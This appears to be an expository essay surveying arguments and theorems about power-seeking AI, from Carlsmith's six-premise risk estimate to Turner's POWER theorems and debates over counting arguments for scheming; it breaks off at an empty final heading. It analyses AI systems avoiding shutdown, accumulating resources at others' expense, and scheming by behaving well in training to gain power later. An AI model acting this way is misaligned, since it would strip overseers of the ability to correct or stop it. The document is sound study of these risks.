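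Some writers had suggested that the case for AI risk had drifted over time. Carlsmith agreed that it had in places, but he thought the basic idea had stayed much the same, and he didn't see himself as replacing it. The idea was that advanced agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reason to disempower people. That description fits Omohundro and Bostrom, but it fits *Value is Fragile* less well because that essay barely discusses how an AI would come to control the future.

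### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column in the table shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
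| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

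The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The third premise, along with the fifth, lowers the product the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would be safe in all circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be difficult to build one that would be safe in the circumstances it actually met. Designers could limit its abilities, monitor it, and train strongly against any power-seeking they could see. Ordinary testing should also reveal many problems unless the system was deceiving its testers. But a company might release a system it didn't fully trust because it was profitable, or because a rival would otherwise get ahead.

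A trillion dollars is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about international cooperation, given the record on climate change. He thought people might still be able to recover from a trillion dollars of damage, so he put the chance of it leading to permanent disempowerment at only 40%.

The last premise depends on the question Yudkowsky started from, because it concerns what AI systems would do with a future they controlled. Carlsmith doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to value the same good things just because those things are right, as some people hope. He says an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't come to think it ought to win just because it became more intelligent. He accepts that advanced AI systems might deserve moral concern and that sharing power with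 them might be right, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately. Someone more optimistic about what AI systems would value could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the total at about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that didn't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added notes to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He didn't give his reasons in the notes and left the original six probabilities unchanged, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to find more likely.

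Small changes in the probabilities can double the figure. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives just under 2%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The figure is best read as a summary of one careful person's opinions, which is roughly how he presents it.

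### The reviews

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and Carlsmith began publishing them in December 2021 in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The dozen reviewers listed there include philosophers, AI safety researchers, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous academic computer scientist. In October 2023 he added reviews by superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

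The reviewers disagreed about whether 5% was too high or too low. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report clear and well reasoned and accepted that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5%, but he thought that figure "much too low". Bales and colleagues cite Thorstad, another reviewer, as someone who questions whether the risk is large enough to deserve attention even as a small chance.

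Judging from his later critique, Thorstad seems to doubt the middle of the argument, between building a capable planner and losing control to it. Soares objected to the argument's structure as well as to Carlsmith's overall probability. He thought it might be more natural to see the risk as something that could come about in many separate ways than as a single chain of events that must all happen.

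Another reviewer made a related complaint. Carlsmith estimates how likely a catastrophe is, but one could instead ask how likely people are to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely improbable. Safety then becomes the outcome with many requirements. If it needed four things to go right and each had an 80% chance, given the others, the chance of being safe would be 41%. Choosing moderate probabilities can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome has to meet all the conditions.

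### Whether many premises bias the total

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct in principle, provided each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. But people may be bad at choosing the numbers. Suppose someone should be 95% sure of each of six premises but feels uncomfortable going above 80%, so assigns 80% to each. The product should be about 74%, but this person will get about 26%. Adding more premises would lower the result further.

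People may also judge a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones are true. To judge the fifth, a reader has to picture a world where companies or governments have already released power-seeking systems and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably overestimate the chance of recovery, because in the world the premise assumes, the institutions that would have to respond have already failed once.

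Carlsmith discusses both problems. He replies that a shorter argument can be misleading too, because it hides how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes really do have many requirements. As a check, he restates the argument with three premises:

- APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
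- The unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These probabilities multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He also rewrites each premise as a claim that things will go well, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

The agreement between the versions is weak evidence, because Carlsmith says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to make his probabilities consistent. Giving the versions to different people and comparing their answers would be more informative.

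Carlsmith concedes that a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that didn't meet his definition might still seek power. The product of his premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and the extra percentage point or two is meant to cover such cases. That adjustment is enough only if these other routes are unlikely, which is why Soares's complaint about the argument's structure matters. A possible bias in the method is a reason to trust the 5% less, but it doesn't by itself support any particular higher number.

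### How the idea spread

Later surveys and career advice organised the whole subject around power-seeking. Hadshar's 2023 review, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, presents it in the title as the route to catastrophe, and an appendix matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's premises.

Bales and colleagues also put the "Problem of Power-Seeking" at the centre of their survey. They ask why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why this could be catastrophic and why anyone would deploy them. The story of King Midas, once the main explanation of the danger, appears only later, to support their reply to people who think designers could simply build safe systems.

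The survey cites Carlsmith repeatedly, including on the usefulness of systems with goals and on competitive pressure. But it also traces the problem to Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom, so it is better evidence that power-seeking had become central than that Carlsmith alone made it central.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, uses the term "power-seeking" in the title of its profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. This seems to be the successor to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. The organisation had considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the new title reflects a change in how it explains the risk rather than in how seriously it takes it.

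The profile's argument is close to Carlsmith's. It argues that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, that those systems may seek power and could succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people might build them without enough safeguards. Because the profile gives career advice, it ends by claiming that more work on the problem would help. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require long-term goals, so the profile describes a narrower class of systems in this respect. The profile also treats power, self-preservation and resistance to changes of goal as separate instrumental goals, whereas Carlsmith counts the last two as ways of gaining or keeping power.

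One of the profile's examples shows how far the explanation had moved from *Value is Fragile*. A system trained on human writing might come to value knowledge, play and learning new skills. These sound like good values, and a system that held them might never be bored or boring. 80,000 Hours thinks it could still be dangerous, because more money and computers would help it learn and play, and people might try to turn it off.

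### What Carlsmith left out

In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's draft, a commenter worried that the narrower definition of the risk could be falsely reassuring, because moving some dangers out of "existential risk from misaligned AI" lowers the estimate for that category without making anyone safer. The commenter thought that giving a broader estimate alongside the narrower one would make this less likely.

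Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure excludes cases where AI gives the wrong people power and cases where a misaligned system causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. Bales and colleagues likewise set aside human error and malicious use, and 80,000 Hours covers other major risks from AI on separate pages.

Christiano's first story is the hardest of these cases for Carlsmith's approach. Carlsmith thought people would probably notice and correct a harmful system that didn't fight back. In Christiano's story they notice too late or not at all, because the harm is spread across thousands of companies and public bodies whose measured results keep improving. People lose the ability to tell what is going wrong, and those who benefit from the current arrangements have little reason to help them. No single machine has to resist being switched off, so every AI system in the story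 might pass Carlsmith's test even though people would have lost control of the future.

The narrower standard also leaves open what a good future would contain. Yudkowsky thought AI designers had to get this substantially right. Carlsmith would rather keep people in control until they understand the choice better, which postpones the question and leaves it to whoever has power by then.

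## The theorems on power-seeking and what they prove

Carlsmith made his argument in ordinary prose, but other researchers have tried to prove parts of it mathematically. A proof makes its assumptions easier to see than thought experiments about chess-playing and coffee-fetching robots do, though it can't show what real machines will do.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares made an early attempt in 2016. They imagined a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions need resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total. It knows exactly where every plan would lead.

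The theorems concern a region the agent is indifferent to, which might be where people live. Suppose the agent has a "cheap lunch" there, meaning a plan that gains resources without permanently using any up. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually replace the energy it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

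A little concern for the region doesn't protect it. Let *u* be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, *b* the score it can get with them, and Δ the most that the state of the region can matter to it. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if

*b* > *u* + Δ

If *u* is 10, *b* is 14 and Δ is 3, the agent takes them, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. If Δ is 5, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might leave the region alone.

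Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions start with enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all the digits, or all but one, in the region the agent doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, the agent burns the digits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, inhabitants who liked their own mix of 0s and 1s would lose it.

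The proofs are easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who found Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model is more useful for showing what an optimist has to argue. In it, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking the region's resources would use up more than it gained. Some people had suggested that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because space contains far more energy, but the Earth's resources could still be worth taking, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

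The model is less informative about survival because the agent stands outside the modeled universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can therefore represent the agent's death only crudely, for instance by a rule that its actions stop having any effect. They also admit that no realistic agent could know everything theirs knows.

### States, actions and rewards

Turner's theorems started with a puzzle in his earlier work rather than with resources. He described the puzzle in September 2021 on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. He had been looking for a way to stop robots from doing accidental damage, such as shoving a box into a corner where nobody could get it out. His method penalised a simulated robot for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. This worked in his experiments, even though the random goals had nothing to do with what anyone wanted. One intuitive explanation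 was that abilities tend to go together, since a dead robot can't do anything. He wanted to know what about the structure of the world made this so.

He used the Markov decision process, the same kind of model that Russell had used against LeCun. It has these parts:

- A state is a complete description of the situation, such as where a robot is and whether it is on.
- An action is something the agent can do in a state. Together, the state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state. How the agent got there makes no difference.
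- A reward function *R* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state.
- The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about what comes next, and one with γ near 1 is very patient.
- A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward.

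A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave. Researchers usually model shutdown this way, and in Turner's version the agent keeps collecting that state's reward for ever. The reward only measures how good that outcome is by the standard of the agent's goal, so a robot can collect it even while it is off.

### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. Capital letters mark the technical quantity:

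POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

V∗(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under a given reward function. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent doesn't control where it starts. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions.

The fraction at the front, (1 − γ) / γ, turns a total into an average per step. A reward of r on every future step adds up to γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr / (1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction gives r again. Without it, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

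Suppose that the agent can move from s to any of *n* terminal states, and that each has an independent reward, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent goes to the best one and stays there, so the POWER of s is the average value of the largest of *n* random numbers. The chance that all *n* are below x is xⁿ, which makes the average

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)

An agent that can reach one terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. With two it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4, so each further option adds less than the one before. An agent that is already shut down has a POWER of 1/2 rather than 0, because some of the random reward functions put a high reward on shutdown.

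POWER can also depend on how patient the agent is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step, since it can choose between two states. For a very patient agent, POWER falls to about 7/12, because the agent can spend at most every other step in the neighbouring state.

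An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition covers ordinary behaviour. A robot that steps back from the top of a staircase is seeking power in this sense, even though it isn't taking anything from anyone.

### What "most reward functions" means

The results so far depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown ever had a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a sense of "most goals" that didn't depend on one distribution. They took any reward function and considered every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

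Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and end up in either state A or state B. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and there are six ways to assign them:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best state | Does the agent stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown | No |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown | No |

The agent does best by staying on in four of the six arrangements, and any three different rewards would give the same count. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes A the best state, and swapping it with B's makes B the best. So for every arrangement in which shutdown is best, there are two in which staying on is best. If staying on gave access to 99 states instead of two, it would be best in 99% of arrangements.

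The full set of arrangements of a reward function is called its orbit. When Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour the first as favour the second. They count every arrangement equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely in practice than others.

### More options, more power

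The paper's two main results both compare sets of possible futures. A future here is a record of how much time the agent would spend in each state if it followed a given policy, with later steps counting for less.

The result about power compares two states. Suppose that swapping the labels of states in pairs turns the futures available from the first state into futures available from the second. The second state then offers everything the first does, under different labels, and perhaps more, so it has at least as much POWER as the first for most distributions of rewards, whatever the discount rate.

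The result about optimal behaviour compares two actions at a fork. It applies if the futures that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of those that follow the other, and if the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking that action at the fork. The action with more options is then optimal for most reward functions. To show that this action also seeks POWER, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can't return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options.

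These conditions are hard to meet because the copy has to be exact, and a little irregular randomness in the environment can spoil it. Turner and colleagues also prove a more easily applied version for agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward. This version compares only the places where an agent could end up, including loops it could repeat forever. Simulated worlds often have the necessary symmetry, for example when they contain several similar rooms.

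Such an agent therefore usually won't end up staying in any one state if it could stay in several others instead. A robot may cross the middle of a room, but for most reward functions it won't stop there for good. The agent can't pass through shutdown and carry on, however, so for most reward functions it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to these endings, ignoring the game's usual score, therefore favour dodging the ghost.

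### A detour and a conjecture

Carlsmith defines power in a way that makes it useful almost automatically, but under Turner's definition an action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. In a small example, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, so that state's POWER is 3/4. Another leads to a state from which the agent can reach two of the same three, with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3, because going through the more powerful state is a detour when one of the two shared final states is best. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example to show that the link between power and optimal behaviour isn't true by definition.

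The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not taking things from other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. This claim matters most for the argument about catastrophe. They say they do not yet understand formally if, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others.

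"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns that its results don't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see exactly which state it is in, and an optimal policy. In real tasks, agents can rarely see their exact state, and trained systems rarely have optimal policies.

An appendix shows why the assumption about optimal policies matters. For any person, there is some policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that everyone therefore has the power to win the lottery. The appendix describes an agent with five possible final states, two of which it can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it can reach the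 three easy states, and would be 5/6 if it could reach all five. Until it finds the rare actions, it has more real control if it heads for the part of the environment it understands, even though the other part has more POWER under the theorem.

### Agents that are easy to redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes in a setting and produces a choice. For an agent that maximises reward, the setting is its reward function.

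The new condition is retargetability. Let *A* be a small set of outcomes, such as being eaten by the ghost, and *B* a larger one, such as ending up with a cherry or an apple. A procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if, whenever its setting makes it favour *A*, rearranging the setting can make it favour *B*. Suppose *n* different rearrangements each do this, always produce permitted settings, and never produce the same setting twice. Then in every orbit, at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

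In the table of rewards above, *n* is 2. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and his co-authors had asked whether more symmetry would mean a stronger tendency, and the new theorem shows that it does.

Many procedures meet the condition, including every procedure that chooses only by the expected utility of outcomes. Even a rule that sends Pac-Man to the ghost on setting 1 and to the fruit on settings 2 to 6 meets it, since five of the six settings keep him alive. A rule that always picks the ghost can't be redirected, so the theorem doesn't cover it. An agent that picks an outcome at random and then works out how to reach it also tends to survive. Pressing buttons at random is different, because it doesn't make every outcome equally likely.

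Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If an agent's reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions would therefore lead an agent that maximises its reward to leave the room.

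Real training depends on what an algorithm discovers. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never left the first room, so no reward for items in other rooms could have changed what it did. Suppose a better algorithm can explore a few more rooms, and its designers assign a value to each kind of item. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with a key, the key must be worth more than the sword the agent could have fetched from another room. Swapping the two values would make the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli think that Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games of this kind, would be even easier to redirect.

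Turner and Tadepalli suggest that learning algorithms are often impressive because people can train them to do many different things. If so, better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable and will more often produce power-seeking agents. This would explain why the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown, since they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. But Turner and Tadepalli call the link between impressiveness and retargetability speculation, and much of their discussion of the game is semi-formal.

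The theorem also depends on what the settings control. Suppose the only safe first move in the game is down the ladder. If the settings attach rewards directly to the five possible moves, four-fifths of them favour a move that kills the agent. The agent tends to survive only if the settings attach rewards to later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also note that some power-seeking is welcome, as when a mapping robot avoids being deactivated. They add that they don't know how to apply their theorem to some infinite environments that the agent can only partly observe.

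### Goals that survive training

Training rules out any goal that would have led to different behaviour during training, so an AI system's goals are not set by shuffling rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the tendency to seek power persists among the remaining goals.

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit that training equally well. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

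Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training either, so training puts no limits on their rewards, and every way of rearranging those rewards is equally compatible with what the agent learned. If the agent can reach and keep returning to *n* states, it avoids shutdown for a majority of the compatible goals, which they put at *n* / (*n* + 1). With three such states, that is 75%.

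The proof again works by swapping rewards, but here shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent can either shut down or go straight to a room and stay there. The room's reward counts ten times as much, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. If the reward is 12 for shutdown and 1 for the room, the agent shuts down, because the room is worth only 10 in total. After a swap, shutdown is worth 1 and the room is worth 120 in total, so the agent stays on. Whenever shutdown is the best choice, its reward is higher than the room's, so swapping the two always changes the decision.

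Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions at the end:

- The agent learns a goal during training, which they treat as a reward function.
- Every compatible goal is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative. Otherwise shutdown could be a way to escape from something worse.
- The agent is patient enough for the states it can revisit to count for more than a single visit.
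- From the new state, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.

The result answers the objection that training narrows the possible goals, but only where training leaves the relevant rewards completely open. It therefore depends heavily on the second and last assumptions. If an agent had practised shutting down in similar situations and learned something that carried over to the new one, its goals there might not be spread evenly.

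### Instincts and symmetries

The abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, places the paper in the dispute between Russell and LeCun. It notes that some researchers speculate that intelligent agents would seek resources and power, while others point out that such agents "need not have human-like power-seeking instincts". The paper's stated aim is to clarify this discussion with the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave.

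In the body of the paper, Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador's article, the 2019 Facebook exchange and Pinker's debate with Russell for the possibility that worries about power-seeking come from imagining machines as people. They then write that the tendency arises "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries", which reads more like an attempt to settle the dispute than to clarify it.

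The verdict is right on the narrow question of instincts, because the proofs don't use any drive to survive or dominate, and the agents still avoid shutdown. But LeCun had already accepted that point in 2019. He and Russell still disagreed about whether designers would choose good objectives and safeguards, and counting rearranged rewards can't settle that. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

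In his interview with AXRP, Turner drew a stronger conclusion than the paper's. He said that if an AI picked the best possible outcome by some rule, only a very small set of rules would lead it to a non-catastrophic one. The theorems don't establish this, because they are about how many goals make it optimal to keep options open, and an agent might do that without harming anyone. Turner later changed his mind about how far the theorems apply to real systems.

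Later papers often dropped the conditions when they cited the result. The abstract of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* attributes power-seeking to most reward functions in fully observable environments, without mentioning the symmetries. Krakovna and Kramar write in their introduction that most reward functions give reinforcement learning agents an incentive to seek power, but immediately add that a trained agent won't necessarily do so. Thorstad, a critic of the theorems, lists the 2021 paper beside Bostrom's among the academic defences of concern about existential risk, and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on its model.

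*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers another formal account of power and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because many of its options can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a move that gains money but loses allies may help with some goals and hinder others. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

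## Turner's reassessment and other objections to the theorems

Turner stands by his proofs, but he no longer thinks that people can learn much about the goals a trained AI will have by counting reward functions. He had heard a version of this objection early on, in an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

### The exchange with Ngo

Ngo thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. He pointed out that the human brain best suited to leaving descendants would probably contain vast amounts of knowledge at birth, but that this doesn't help anyone predict what people do.

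Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He conceded that the proofs he knew of covered only algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo answered that finding an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world.

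Turner answered this well by pointing out that he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals go better when an agent stays on, a capable agent can see it too, even if it is far from optimal. The 2022 theorems strengthen this reply because they don't assume optimal behaviour.

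But Ngo also argued that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions its designers could write. Neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan for outcomes. Agents could then do well under almost any reward function without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important, but he still strongly doubted that his idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

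Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that failing to listen to him had been "a serious error" that made Turner's work much less useful.

### What reward does in training

Turner set out his new view in a 2022 post called *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as a way to build agents that maximise reward. Turner points out that in most modern methods reward is just a number in the rule for adjusting the network. For a common family of algorithms, the rule is roughly

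new θ = θ + α × *A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The probability that it takes action *a* in state *s* is π(*a* | *s*), and the last term gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. *A* measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and α is the learning rate, which scales the steps. Reward enters only through *A*, so it affects how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely.

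Suppose a tiny network has one parameter, which a standard S-shaped curve converts into the probability that the network turns left. The probability starts at 50%, and the network turns left and does better than expected. If α is 1 and *A* is 2, the probability rises to about 73%. If *A* is only 0.2, it rises to about 52%. Training has strengthened the network's tendency to turn left, but the network has no record of the reward and no desire for more of it.

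A larger network could still learn to pursue reward. Turner thinks the best argument for this is that human brains seem to learn partly through reward, and people often care about things closely related to it. But whether a particular network pursues reward depends on what it has learned, which the training rule alone doesn't determine.

The theorems count reward functions, and the share that favours staying on isn't the probability that a trained agent's goal will favour it. If staying on is best under four of six arrangements of rewards, training on two of those six might still produce the same network, and training on just one might produce networks with different goals on different runs. A network may also learn a goal other than the one its designers rewarded, as the CoinRun agent did.

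In May 2023 Turner put a warning at the top of a 2021 post about the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had originally claimed in the post that the theory was beginning to explain why alignment was so hard by default. He added a similar warning to another post on the subject, and disclaimers to the 2021 paper.

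### Counting schemers and counting sums

In a memo written for a retreat and posted in March 2024, Turner said he had misdirected "thousands of hours" to proving the theorems because of the mistaken idea that AI is a reward maximiser. He blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for spreading this idea, though one commenter thought this unfair because reinforcement learning had changed so much since Bostrom wrote the book.

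The memo's main target was a different counting argument, from Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can gain power afterwards. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well in training, and other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Like the popular reading of Turner's theorems, this argument uses the number of possible goals to predict what a trained system will probably be like.

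Turner borrowed his reply from a draft of an essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 10,000 whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and so 100 million ordered pairs of them. Each pair could have any of 19,999 answers, from 0 to 19,998. The number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is therefore

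19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^430,100,828

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of these sums. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 possible functions get all 992 right, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost every other sum. The share that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

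In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. So training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless they have a reason not to. The resulting probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, any event has a 50% chance.

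Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The arithmetic example can't support a number that low, since it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to rule it out. Belrose and Pope also briefly offer some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers, but Turner claims in his memo only that the counting argument is close to worthless as evidence.

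Carlsmith replied in the comments that the way networks learn addition may be weak evidence about which goals they learn. He gave the example of a man called Bob, who ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knew nothing about Bob's tastes would reasonably think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob had played golf, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't change that judgement much. Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about what training favours should quickly outweigh a count of this kind.

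### Hubinger's other way of counting

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments himself, replied that he had always meant to count programs, represented as infinite strings of 0s and 1s, rather than functions. If a program needs *n* bits and ignores everything after them, the fraction of all strings that begin with it is 2^−*n*, so each extra bit halves a program's share. A short rule for addition therefore has a much larger share than a long table of memorised answers. This count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

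Hubinger then applied the same count to goals. Suppose the simplest goal that makes an AI behave well without scheming takes *a* bits to specify. A schemer needs *l* bits to have a long-term goal of any kind, and *b* more bits to say which. Let *a* be 20, *l* be 15 and *b* be 10. The well-behaved goal is simpler than any particular schemer's goal, which takes 25 bits. But there are 2^10 such schemers, and together their share is

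2^10 × 2^−25 = 2^−15

This is 32 times the well-behaved goal's share. By this count, schemers have the larger share whenever *l* is smaller than *a*, an assumption Hubinger acknowledges people could dispute.

Hubinger's reply avoids the comparison with addition, but it needs a measure of how simple a goal is for a neural network to learn, and nobody has one. In the comments, one of the essay's two authors objected that neural networks don't work like the abstract computers in Hubinger's argument. Turner thought the argument was relevant only if it was about settings of a network's parameters, and wrote that Hubinger agreed that nobody understands those well enough to count them. Hubinger called this kind of theorising "quite fraught" and preferred to rely on experiments.

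Hubinger's defence doesn't easily extend to the theorems, because they give every arrangement of rewards equal weight. Turner had tried to relax this assumption in 2021 by showing that if some reward function makes it best not to seek power, a rearranged version that takes only a little more code to describe makes it best to seek power. Simple reward functions therefore can't all be safe. But if the rearrangement took ten extra bits, the result would guarantee only that the power-seeking functions had at least about a thousandth of the probability of the others. Turner thought the true share was probably much higher, but he hadn't proved it.

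### What Turner still accepts

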